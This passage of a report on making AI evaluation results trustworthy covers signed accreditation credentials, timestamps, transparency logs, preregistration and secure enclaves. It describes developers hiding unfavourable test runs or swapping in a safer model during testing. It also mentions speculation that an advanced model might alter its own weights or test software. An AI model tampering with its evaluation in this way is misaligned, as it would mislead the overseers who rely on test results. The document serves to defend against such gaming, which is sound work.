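  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "EvaluatorAccreditation"],
  "issuer": "did:web:accreditor.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-01-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2027-12-31T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "did:webvh:QmX4...:evaluator.example",
    "accreditedFor": "refusal testing of language models"
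  },
  "credentialStatus": {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "4812"
  }
}
```

The last field lets the issuer withdraw the credential early. The issuer signs and publishes a status list, a row of ones and zeros with one position for each credential. This credential has position 4,812, and a 1 there means the issuer has revoked it. The list must have at least 131,072 positions so that an issuer that sees someone download it cannot tell which credential they are checking. Uncompressed, a list of that size takes up 16 kilobytes.

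Selective disclosure lets a holder show part of a credential and hide the rest. One common technique uses salted hashes, as the evaluator did for its secret prompts. The issuer signs the list of hashes, and the holder reveals only the facts it wants to share. An evaluator could prove that it has staff with security clearance without naming them. Selective disclosure matters less for the accreditation itself, which an evaluator will normally want everyone to see.

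### From the report back to a trusted issuer

The example of the 1,000 prompts uses keys, decentralised identifiers and credentials together. The accreditation body in the example is invented, and accreditation of AI evaluators is still at an early stage.

1. The accreditation body examines the evaluator's staff and methods. It also asks the evaluator to sign a random number, which shows that the evaluator controls its DID.
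2. The body issues the credential above.
3. The evaluator runs the test on 3 March, signs the record of 37 violations and attaches the credential. The signature names the evaluator's DID and the key it used.
4. The reader resolves the evaluator's DID, finds that key and checks the signature on the record.
5. The reader confirms that the credential names the same DID, covers refusal testing and was valid on 3 March, and looks up position 4,812 in the status list.
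6. The reader resolves the accreditation body's DID and checks the signature on the credential.
7. The reader looks for the accreditation body on its own list of trusted issuers. If the body isn't there, the reader looks for a credential that someone else has issued to it, and repeats the process.

The impostor with the 12 violations now fails at step 5. The impostor can copy the credential because it is public, but the credential names the real evaluator's DID, and the impostor has no key for that DID.

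In did:webvh, a reader can find a DID owner's credentials by adding "/whois" to the DID, if the owner has published them there. Curran and colleagues give the example of a country that imports minerals and wants to know whether to believe a mining company's shipping record. The company has a credential from an auditor that the importer has never heard of. The auditor has a credential from the London Metal Exchange, which the importer does know, so the importer doesn't need to check any further.

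The chain of accreditations always ends at a list that the reader chose. Two shell companies could accredit each other, and every signature would still pass verification. A credential for testing hacking skills could accompany a report about biology, and the software will detect the mismatch only if someone has programmed it to compare the credential's scope with the test. The status list normally shows only whether a credential is valid now. If the body withdraws the accreditation in June, a reader in July can't tell from the list whether it was valid on 3 March, unless someone kept a copy from that day. Accreditation is evidence about an organisation in general, and a competent evaluator can still make a mistake in a particular test.

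### Certificates, Sigstore, seals and the vLEI

An evaluator can link a key to its name without a DID. The oldest common way is a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority states that a public key belongs to a particular domain or organisation. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of accepted authorities, so most readers already have the software to check a certificate. But any authority on the list can vouch for any name. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google's domains.

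Certificates can also identify software. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) rates short-lived certificates for running programs as the most mature way to authenticate AI agents. Such a certificate shows which program is running but cannot guarantee what it will do next. An evaluator with automated tests could use one to show which of its machines produced a result, but the organisation should still sign the report because a program has no legal standing.

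Sigstore, a free service for signing software, removes the need to guard a key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts ten minutes and ties a new key to that account. The signer uses the key once and discards it, which leaves no old key to steal, and a public log records the signature. However, anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner. The reader must trust both the login provider and Sigstore, and usually sees an email address or the name of a code repository instead of a legal name. OpenSSF's format for signing models already works with Sigstore, so an evaluator could use the same tools to sign the weights and the report.

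For a report that may end up in court, an EU qualified electronic seal has an advantage over the other options, because EU law presumes that the sealed document is unaltered and came from the organisation named. Every member state must recognise the seal, but courts elsewhere need not make that presumption. The seal is the organisational counterpart of a personal signature. A government-supervised provider checks the organisation and issues the certificate, and the organisation must keep its key in an approved device.

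The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) is a digital version of the 20-character code that identifies companies in financial markets. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees those codes, authorises issuers to check companies and give them credentials. A company can then issue credentials to its officers, so a reader could confirm that the evaluator's head of testing had authority to sign. The vLEI works across borders, but trust in every credential ultimately depends on GLEIF. It also uses its own credential format, which ordinary software for W3C credentials may not be able to read.

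All four options identify the signer, but none shows that the signer can test AI models. The accreditation body could show this by issuing a verifiable credential, or by publishing a signed list of approved evaluators and their keys on its website.

### The dispute over decentralised identifiers

Supporters of DIDs want to avoid dependence on a central provider, which can fail, leak data or shut someone out. Mazzocca and colleagues make this case mainly for individuals, who now rely on companies such as Google to log in to other services. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) extend it to AI agents, arguing that a central registrar is a poor fit for software that people can copy and delete very quickly, on platforms that don't trust one another. This argument may hold for agents, but it doesn't apply to an evaluator, which is a lasting organisation with an address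 and a bank account.

A more ambitious proposal, *A Blockchain-Enabled Approach to Cross-Border Compliance and Trust* (Kulothungan, 2025), would put the whole process on a blockchain. Each AI system in the financial sector would have a DID that records its purpose, risk class and compliance status. Accredited auditors in different countries would record their findings on a shared ledger, and programs on the ledger would schedule audits and update each system's status. This is meant to let a regulator in one country rely on an audit from another.

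The design loses much of the independence that makes blockchains attractive, because only authorised parties could use the ledger and members of the public could not check an audit themselves. A worse problem is that auditors could hold the proposed digital token and earn rewards that depend on how well AI systems comply. The rewards would be higher for high-risk systems. This would give auditors a financial reason to find that a system complies. A plain database with signed entries would let regulators share audits without creating that incentive.

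Ontology, a blockchain company that sells identity products, proposes signing the individual judgements behind AI benchmarks. Its *When benchmarks break* starts from a public dispute over METR's graph of time horizons, which shows the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Ontology wants each person who contributes a judgement to a benchmark to have a DID, and each judgement to be a signed credential that names the version of the scoring rules. If the rules turned out to be faulty, the issuer could revoke the affected credentials, and an auditor who had all the credentials could recompute the result under either the faulty or the corrected rules.

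Recording the version of the rules with every judgement would make some disputes easier to settle. But by Ontology's own account, the critics of METR's graph objected to how METR had compiled the judgements and how people read the result, and signatures on each judgement would not show which side was right. An evaluator could also record the version in an ordinary signed file, without DIDs or Ontology's products.

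The best-known criticism of DIDs came from browser makers. Forty W3C members supported making version 1.0 a standard, but Google, Apple and Mozilla formally objected, according to a mailing-list message from Vescent. *14C/ Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, a set of notes by Reed and Sabadello, who helped write the standard, reproduces the objections. Google argued that the core standard was useful only with methods, and that none of the registered methods had passed provisional status. It wanted at least three to be ready first. Mozilla complained that there were more than 50 methods with no practical way to work together, and that the design encouraged people to invent more. Both companies also objected that some methods ran on a single server and that others relied on blockchains that waste electricity. Microsoft supported publication but asked for one method that all software would have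 to support.

Defenders replied that W3C had told the working group not to define methods, and that every method produces a document in the same format. One participant predicted that the market would reduce the number of methods. W3C's *Disposition of comments and Director's decision on DiD 1.0* (2022) records that the director overruled the objections.

The objectors were right about the number of methods. By September 2025 there were more than 200, and Trust Over IP's *2025-09-16 Meeting Notes* (2025) record that the market had not chosen between them. W3C's *DRAFT DID Methods Working Group Charter* would create a group to standardise at least one short-lived method, one web-based method and one fully decentralised method. Champin (2025), a W3C staff member, said in December 2025 that the charter was stuck because the group needed a co-chair, and it was still waiting in February 2026,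 according to Sporny (2026). The complaint about electricity is weaker now, at least for did:ethr, because Ethereum stopped using energy-intensive proof of work in September 2022.

The criticism that DIDs add little to ordinary certificates may matter more to evaluators than the objections the browser makers raised. A reader who checks a did:web identifier relies on a domain name and a certificate authority, just like a reader who checks a certificate. Outside authorities also still administer the credentials, even if people own their DIDs, as a critic quoted in PortSwigger's *DID promises to give web users more control over their digital identities* pointed out.

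### What a few dozen evaluators need

Many of these arguments depend on there being millions of users. If only 40 organisations in the world tested advanced AI models for outside readers, an accreditation body could publish all their keys on one signed page, and a regulator could check the list by telephone. Even post-quantum keys, at 1,312 bytes each, would take up only about 52 kilobytes in total, less than most photographs.

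Portability becomes a problem when evaluators change their keys. If each of the 40 evaluators is on ten national lists and changes its key once a year, officials have to make 400 updates a year, and the slowest might leave a stolen key on a list for weeks. If the lists contain DIDs instead, each evaluator updates its own DID document and the lists stay as they are. This saves officials work, though a certificate authority that every country accepted could achieve much the same.

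An evaluator that a government or a powerful developer wanted to silence would be safer if it did not depend on a single registry. With did:webvh, an evaluator that lost its domain could move to a new one and keep its history, provided it had turned on that option when it created the DID. The accreditation body could still revoke the evaluator's credential, so the evaluator would also need credentials from several bodies in different countries.

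The number of DID methods is less of a problem for 40 evaluators, because a group that small can agree on one. The best candidate is did:webvh, since it keeps the history needed to check old reports and can be hosted on an ordinary website. An evaluator working mainly in Europe could start with a qualified seal and add a DID when readers elsewhere ask for one.

Ontology's plan would increase the number of signers, because one large benchmark can involve thousands of human graders. These graders move between projects, so a DID that they keep from one employer to the next would be of some use, and selective disclosure could keep their names private. Most readers will still deal only with the evaluator, which can check its graders itself and sign for their work.

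## Fixing the date and exposing missing results: public logs

The evaluator enters the date on a signed report, and the signature does not prove that the date is correct. The signature on the record of 37 violations shows that someone used the evaluator's key to sign a file dated "3 March", but the evaluator could have written and signed that file in May. The signature also covers only one file, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the evaluator ran the test once or 27 times.

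### A stolen key and a false date

Suppose a thief copies the evaluator's private key on 10 June, and the evaluator revokes the key two days later. The thief writes a report that lists 12 violations for Model M instead of 37, gives it the genuine report's date of 3 March, and signs it. Both reports now have valid signatures. Readers could reject everything signed with the revoked key, but they would lose the genuine report. If they instead accepted everything dated before 10 June, they would also accept the forgery.

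An outside timestamp can distinguish the genuine report from one forged with the stolen key. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the evaluator sends a hash of its signed report, but not the report itself, to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock and signs the hash and time together. The genuine report has a timestamp from March, which the thief cannot get for a forgery without the authority's help. Readers can then accept reports signed with the revoked key only if their timestamps are older than the theft. An evaluator that doesn't know when the theft happened has to name the earliest date it could have happened and re-sign any genuine reports it issued after that.

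OpenTimestamps instead anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, so readers need not rely on one authority's clock. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), a study of AI-written programs, the researchers sealed their plan on 4 August 2026 with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments before drawing the random numbers that assigned the study's conditions. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives a hash of its plan and a time of 09:16:03 on 26 October. It acknowledges that only the researchers' private repository records that time, so a reader can check a copy of the plan against the hash but has to take the date on trust.

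### How a transparency log works

An evaluator can collect 27 timestamps and show the reader only one. A transparency log puts the entries on a public list instead. It works in five steps.

1. Submission: the evaluator sends the signed report, or just a hash of it, to the log's operator, who checks the signature.
2. Receipt: the operator adds the entry to the end of a Merkle tree and returns a signed receipt.
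3. Inclusion proof: the operator proves that the entry is in the tree, just as an evaluator does for a single transcript.
4. Consistency proof: the operator shows that today's log is yesterday's log with new entries added. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had four entries. Once it has eight, the operator supplies one hash that covers entries five to eight. The reader hashes the old root together with it and should get the new root. If the operator has changed any of the first four entries, the values won't match.
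5. Witnessing: independent organisations check each new root against the last one they saw, and sign it if the two are consistent.

Without the fifth step, the operator could keep two lists, one for the regulator that includes an embarrassing report and one for customers that omits it. Each list would pass the inclusion and consistency checks. If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, both lists can pass only if at least one witness signs both.

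Crosby and Wallach showed that even a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof, according to *Right to History* (2026).

A log also helps an evaluator discover that someone has stolen its key. If readers accept only logged reports, the thief has to publish the forgery in the log under the evaluator's name, where the evaluator can see it. Old entries would remain useful even if someone broke the signature scheme years later, as long as others had kept copies of the log's early roots.

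Some products offer only part of this. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that issues signed receipts for AI policy decisions. It has no public service or witnesses, so the paper calls it a local evidence mechanism. A customer offered a "tamper-evident" log should ask who outside the company keeps copies of its roots.

### SCITT

The IETF's general design for such logs is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe it in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, which the IETF published as RFC 9943 in June 2026. The RFC is a Proposed Standard, so it has the formal approval that the drafts for model and agent records lack. A companion document on how software should submit entries was still in the publication queue, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency,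 and Trust (scitt)*.

In SCITT's terms, the evaluator is an issuer, the report is a signed statement and the log is a transparency service. The service must check the issuer's signature and apply a registration policy, which it must publish in the log. Once the evaluator attaches the service's receipt to the report, readers can check both offline. Microsoft documents one such service, whose policies can restrict who submits statements and in what format. A log for AI evaluations could use such a policy to reject reports that omit the system prompt or the number of attempts.

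The standard leaves several decisions to whoever runs the log. Services must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. They must prevent conflicting versions of the log, but the standard does not require witnesses or any other specific method. If someone steals the service's own signing key, the service can roll its log back to a point before the theft, and entries after that point would need new receipts. An evaluator can reduce this risk by registering each report with two services.

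Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register false statements, or register some statements and hold back others.

### Twenty-seven variants and one published score

A well-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a leaderboard that is very influential in the industry. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) drew on data from two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that a few large developers could test many unreleased variants in private and withdraw scores they didn't like.

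Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard. Singh and colleagues counted another 16 on the vision leaderboard. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the developer, which it does not name, then made one model public, in second place. The researchers could not see the private scores, so they could not confirm that the published model had scored highest.

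The researchers measured how much a second submission can raise a developer's best score. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

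LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. LMArena is right about the margin of error, but this does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose the higher of two scores benefits from chance, and each extra try increases the benefit.

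Singh and colleagues wanted the site to ban withdrawals and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. The site's April 2026 rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants and see the results privately. But if a developer tested a model before release, its score is marked preliminary until enough new votes come in after release. The new votes remove the advantage of choosing a variant that scored well by luck, provided that the early votes no longer count, but they do not reveal how many variants the developer tried.

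The same thing can happen with the 1,000-prompt test. Suppose Model M's true violation rate is 3.7%. The standard error of one run is √(0.037 × 0.963 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. Now suppose a developer honestly runs the test 27 times and publishes only the lowest figure. The lowest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard errors below the mean, so the published rate would average about 2.5%, which is 1.2 points too low. With only five runs, it would still average about 3.0%.

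Every statement in that report would be true, because the model really gave those answers and the signature is valid. Readers couldn't tell from the confidence interval that anything was wrong either. For 25 violations in 1,000, it runs from 1.7% to just under 3.7%, so the true rate falls slightly outside it. Results would vary less between runs that reuse the same prompts if the model nearly always fails on some prompts and passes on others, but the developer could increase the variation by changing the system prompt between runs.

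Readers usually can't tell whether a developer has done this. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) observes that recent system cards from some of the largest developers give little information about why the developers chose the tests they reported, or whether they ran others. Readers also rarely have another party's result to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected public scores for 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, and 98.2% of those pairs had results from only one party.

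### Registering the test before running it

Most jurisdictions require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance. Carro and colleagues propose a similar step for AI evaluations. With a transparency log, the evaluator would record the model, the prompts, the code, the grader and the result that would count as a pass before each run. After the run, it would log the result with a link to the first entry. If a developer registered 27 runs and published the result of only one, anyone could see that 26 results were missing. A run that failed for technical reasons would also need a closing entry, so that readers wouldn't mistake it for a hidden result.

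Other proposals would register more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) would include the categories of harm, the rates the test should be able to detect and the sampling strategy. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, developers should state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

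One existing tool for this is PRML, from the Estonian company Falsify. Before the run, it creates a file with nine fields, including the metric, the dataset and the pass threshold. It hashes the file and obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp, and users can add an entry to Sigstore's public log. Afterwards, anyone can check the receipt offline. The developer's funding appeal, Manifund's *PRML*, claims only that the tool proves the threshold was set before the run. The tool cannot yet link the file to evidence from the run, so someone could register a plan and then report a different run.

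The appeal also describes a check of 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could work out the rule for passing in only three of them. But there may be less demand for registration than this suggests. One assurance firm told Falsify that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing, and adoption is close to zero by the appeal's own account. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a preregistration link, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection. The field is new, so the blanks don't prove that nobody had registered a plan.

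*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, from April 2026, applies the same idea to the scoring of funding applications. When the agency adopts a policy, it signs the policy's manifest, which contains the hashes of the approved model, rubric and prompt, and publishes it in a transparency log. Applicants never see the rubric, so they can't write their proposals to suit it. If an unsuccessful applicant appeals, an auditor can check that the agency used the rubric it had approved beforehand, not one written later to justify the decision. Each scored application also gets a timestamp and an entry in a second log.

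The paper recognises that an agency has a conflict of interest if it keeps its own manifest, and suggests that a regulator or another independent body keep it instead. Its list of six threats does not include an agency that scores a proposal five times and logs only the score it prefers. To prevent this, the agency would have to log each proposal before scoring it and log any later scoring as a separate entry.

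### Runs that nobody registered

A developer can also run the test 27 times in private, pick the variant that did best, and only then register what looks like its first run. If the low score was luck, an honest new run will tend to come out closer to 3.7%. The developer could avoid this by passing off the old transcripts as new. To prevent that, the evaluator can draw the 1,000 prompts from a much larger pool, using a public random number published only after registration. A variant tuned to the whole pool would still keep its advantage.

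Outside researchers can sometimes register a plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its protocol and its rules for which future models would qualify on 25 March 2026. The researchers tested six models released after that date, so they could not have tried the protocol on those models first. This doesn't work for developers, who have their own models long before release.

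Readers can detect missing runs only if developers must register every run, or if somebody else controls the test. A law or contract could require registration, so that an unregistered run discovered through computing records or a former employee would itself be a breach. Relying parties can add pressure by refusing reports that have no receipt from a log they trust, as Birkholz and colleagues advise.

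If an independent body holds the prompts, the developer has to ask for each run, and the body can log every request, so the log would show how many runs the developer asked for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. But a developer whose API receives the prompts can save them and repeat the test in private, so the body would need either new prompts each time or a way to run the model where the developer can't see the prompts.

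*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make forecasts, records every agent's performance on a public blockchain instead of relying on developers to report it, so a developer can't hide an agent's bad months from buyers. However, if the benchmark does not check who owns each agent, a developer could enter many agents under unrelated names and advertise only the best one.

### What Certificate Transparency caught

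The best-known logs of this kind record websites' certificates. Engineers developed this system, called Certificate Transparency, after the DigiNotar break-in. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by Symantec issued a pre-certificate (a preliminary version made for logging) for google.com without a request from Google. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, report that Google discovered it through the logs and traced it to an internal test at Symantec. It was valid for only one day, and they had no reason to think it had put users at risk.

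Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google (2015) then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. After another audit, Symantec admitted to another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice back to April 2009. The logs let an outsider show that Symantec's account of its own conduct was incomplete, and a reader of evaluation reports would need the same ability to catch selective reporting.

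A log is much less useful if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until other people reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare runs a log monitor for its customers, but the monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare had also not turned alerts on for all its domains, because it received too many. It called the discovery lucky, because most of the software that uses the service does not require certificates to be logged.

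### A log with few entries and few readers

A log of AI evaluations would be tiny in comparison. If 40 evaluators each registered 50 reports a year, the log would gain 2,000 entries, which would take up less than 10 megabytes even with post-quantum signatures. One person could read all of them. Regulators and universities could keep complete copies, compare them every week and act as the witnesses. At that size, a signed list sent to ten organisations would work almost as well as a Merkle tree.

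Finding readers who could recognise a problem would be harder. Google knew which certificates it had requested, so it could immediately recognise one it hadn't. An evaluator could spot a forged report under its own name in the same way. But if a developer leaves out 26 runs, usually only its own staff know they took place, so an outsider who reads every entry will find nothing wrong.

Enforcement would also be weaker. A few browser makers can make a certificate almost useless by rejecting it, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log what they issue. No one has similar power over AI evaluations yet. A regulator could accept only registered tests, and a large customer could require them in its contracts.

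Developers who don't want public entries to reveal their unreleased models can log a commitment in place of each model's name and open the commitment when they release the model. Competitors would still see how many tests a developer was running and when, but the number of runs has to stay public because readers need it to judge the published score.

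## Showing that the test ran as described: secure enclaves

A public log can show that the evaluator registered its test of Model M beforehand and published the result afterwards, but not that Model M produced the 1,000 replies. The developer could have put a more cautious model behind the API for the day of the test. The hash of the weights in the record doesn't rule this out, because it is only the developer's claim about which model was tested.

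The evaluator could remove this doubt by running the weights on its own machines, but developers rarely share them. Advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and the security of their weights is increasingly a matter of national security, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep its test secret. The evaluator also risks having its test prompts end up in training data if it sends them to the developer's API.

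A secure enclave lets both sides load their secrets into an isolated, encrypted part of a computer that neither can see into. The chip then signs a statement of what ran there.

### From the chip's key to a checked measurement

An enclave's guarantees start with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor at the factory. Each chip gets a different set, from which it derives a private key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

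When an enclave starts, the processor creates a second, temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The cloud company that owns the machine can pause or stop the enclave, but it can read the memory only in encrypted form.

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program, had little memory and needed specially written software. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary software can run inside. Large AI models also need graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a built-in identity, produces its own hardware attestation and can exchange encrypted data with the main processor.

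For the test of Model M, the two sides would use an enclave in six steps.

1. Measurement: as the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The hashes cover the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the test.
2. New key: the enclave generates a key pair for this session only.
3. Challenge: the evaluator sends a nonce, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
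4. Hardware attestation: the chip signs the measurements, its firmware version, the nonce and the enclave's new public key.
5. Comparison: the evaluator traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer, checks the nonce and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the agreed software should produce. The developer does the same with its own nonce.
6. Release: if everything matches, the evaluator encrypts its prompts with the enclave's public key, and the developer does the same with its weights.

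Including the public key stops the machine's operator from showing a genuine attestation from one machine while collecting the secrets on another.

A customer who reads the report in June can't send a nonce to an enclave that shut down in March, so they have to rely on the saved attestation and a log entry that shows when the attestation existed.

*Auditor in a box*, an essay on tools for outside auditors, argues that an enclave lets others check exactly which code ran, rather than rely on someone's promise about how they handled data. That description is fair if the reader knows what the code does and the measurement covers everything that affects the result.

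### What the measurement has to cover

An incomplete measurement is perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For example, settings supplied when a program starts can change its behavior without changing its hash. The security company Trail of Bits stressed the same problem when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service, which also uses enclaves.

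Suppose that, in the test of Model M, the system prompt and the switch for the safeguards are in an unmeasured settings file. The developer could lower the violation rate by turning the safeguards on, and the attestation would still match every reference value. The evaluator should therefore have the enclave hash the settings too and include the hash in the signed data. The same applies to the weights, because they are usually too large to include in the software the chip measures at startup.

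An enclave could add a block like this to the evaluator's record, again with invented values:

```json
"execution": {
  "hardware": "Intel TDX, NVIDIA H100",
  "measurement": "5c90ee...",
  "nonce": "a7d314...",
  "signed_hashes": {
    "weights": "9f2c41...",
    "settings": "60b1fd...",
    "prompts_root": "c81e5b...",
    "test_code": "d2297a...",
    "result": "f08c36..."
  },
  "attestation_checked_by": "evaluator"
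}
```

This fixes the weakest point in the original record, which was that the hash of the weights came from the developer alone. The hash now comes from software that both sides checked, running on the machine that produced the answers.

The measurement also describes the enclave only as it was at the start. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attestable Builds* that in SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the guarantees of attestation stop once the machine has booted. An attacker who took over the operating system an hour later could swap files, and the original attestation would still look valid. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tried to alter its own weights or test software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. A measurement taken at the start can't detect such a change, so the enclave would need additional software that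 keeps checking during the run.

### Reproducible builds and reference values

People can read source code, but a computer runs a binary, the file that a compiler produces from the source. The hash of a binary doesn't reveal which source it came from. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders on the company's build server added code to its updates without changing the source, so an auditor who read all of the source would not have found the added code.

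A reproducible build removes this gap. The build process always produces the same binary, bit for bit, from the same source, so anyone can rebuild the software and calculate the reference value independently. Not every reader has to do this, because if the developer has substituted a different binary, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

Making a build reproducible can take years, because the time of day, the order in which the computer lists files and the name of a folder can all change the output. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. The share of its packages that nobody could reproduce fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. Some builds also include digital signatures, which usually depend on secret random numbers and so differ each time.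 Outsiders can't rebuild closed-source software.

Hugenroth and colleagues propose compiling the software inside an enclave instead. The enclave downloads the source code, records its hash, compiles it in a sandbox (a walled-off area within the enclave) and obtains an attestation that links the source to the binary. In their tests, this added 42 seconds at the start and lengthened the build itself by about 14%, or by up to 68% with a stricter sandbox. An AI developer could use this method to show that the secret program running its model was compiled from the source code that an auditor had reviewed under a confidentiality agreement.

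Unlike rebuilding the software, relying on such an attestation requires the reader to trust the chip's manufacturer. The two methods also work together. If enclaves from several manufacturers all run the same reproducible build and produce the same binary, the reader needs only one of those manufacturers to be honest, and doesn't have to decide which.

Neither method covers the lowest layers, which are the processor's internal instructions and the firmware of its security unit. These are closed-source, so the reader has to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one victim. The attestation also identifies the firmware's security version, so the reader can reject outdated firmware.

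### Preparing, auditing and serving a model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a process for testing a model in an enclave and then proving to customers that they are using the model that was tested. Its three protocols are Prepare, AttestableAudit and Inference. In each one, an enclave boots from a published software image, generates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing its public key.

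**Prepare** makes a quantised copy of a model that is too large for the test enclave. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts model M and sends it in. The enclave decrypts M, produces the smaller copy Mq, and hashes both. It sends Mq back to the developer encrypted and publishes an attestation linking the two hashes, so that others can confirm that Mq came from M without seeing either model.

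Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then deploy M and use this link to convince others that a test of Mq is a valid approximation. The link proves only where Mq came from. In their trials, copies at 2, 4 and 8 bits gave toxic replies to 10, 12 and 11 of 500 prompts. These similar counts are reassuring for an ordinary model, but they are too small to detect a small difference. The trials also don't rule out a model built to change its behavior when quantised.

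AttestableAudit runs the test in a secure enclave. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs them in a sandbox so that malicious code from either side can't interfere with the measurements. It outputs only one aggregated result, R, and publishes it in a transparency log with an attestation that should tie R to the hashes of the model, code and data. The enclave then shuts down.

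The paper's text describes an attestation that covers R, but its pseudocode mistakenly signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes R separately. If a system implemented the pseudocode exactly, a forger could attach a different score to a genuine attestation, so a real system has to include R in the signed data.

This protocol could also help expose missing results. The enclave publishes one attestation before it receives any secrets and another at the end of the run. If the log records both kinds, a run that someone stops halfway leaves only the first attestation, with no result. As with any public log, runs that a developer makes elsewhere stay hidden.

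The **inference** protocol is for customers. A new enclave downloads the attestations from the first two protocols and includes them in its own attestation. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the attestations. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R. If the answer is dangerous, the customer can take the statement to a regulator as evidence that the answer came from a model with a good score.

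For a customer, this is the most valuable of the three protocols, because it ties the model on sale to the model that passed. An ordinary API gives the customer only the model's name. The signed data would also have to include the developer's system prompt, or the customer could get the tested weights with untested instructions. Schnabl and colleagues also acknowledge that enclaves do not prevent a customer from sending carefully chosen prompts, which might be enough to steal information about the model.

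### What the prototype cost

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and quantised it to 4 bits to fit in memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum for summaries, MMLU for multiple-choice questions and ToxicChat for toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same quantised model on ordinary processors and the 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

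| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

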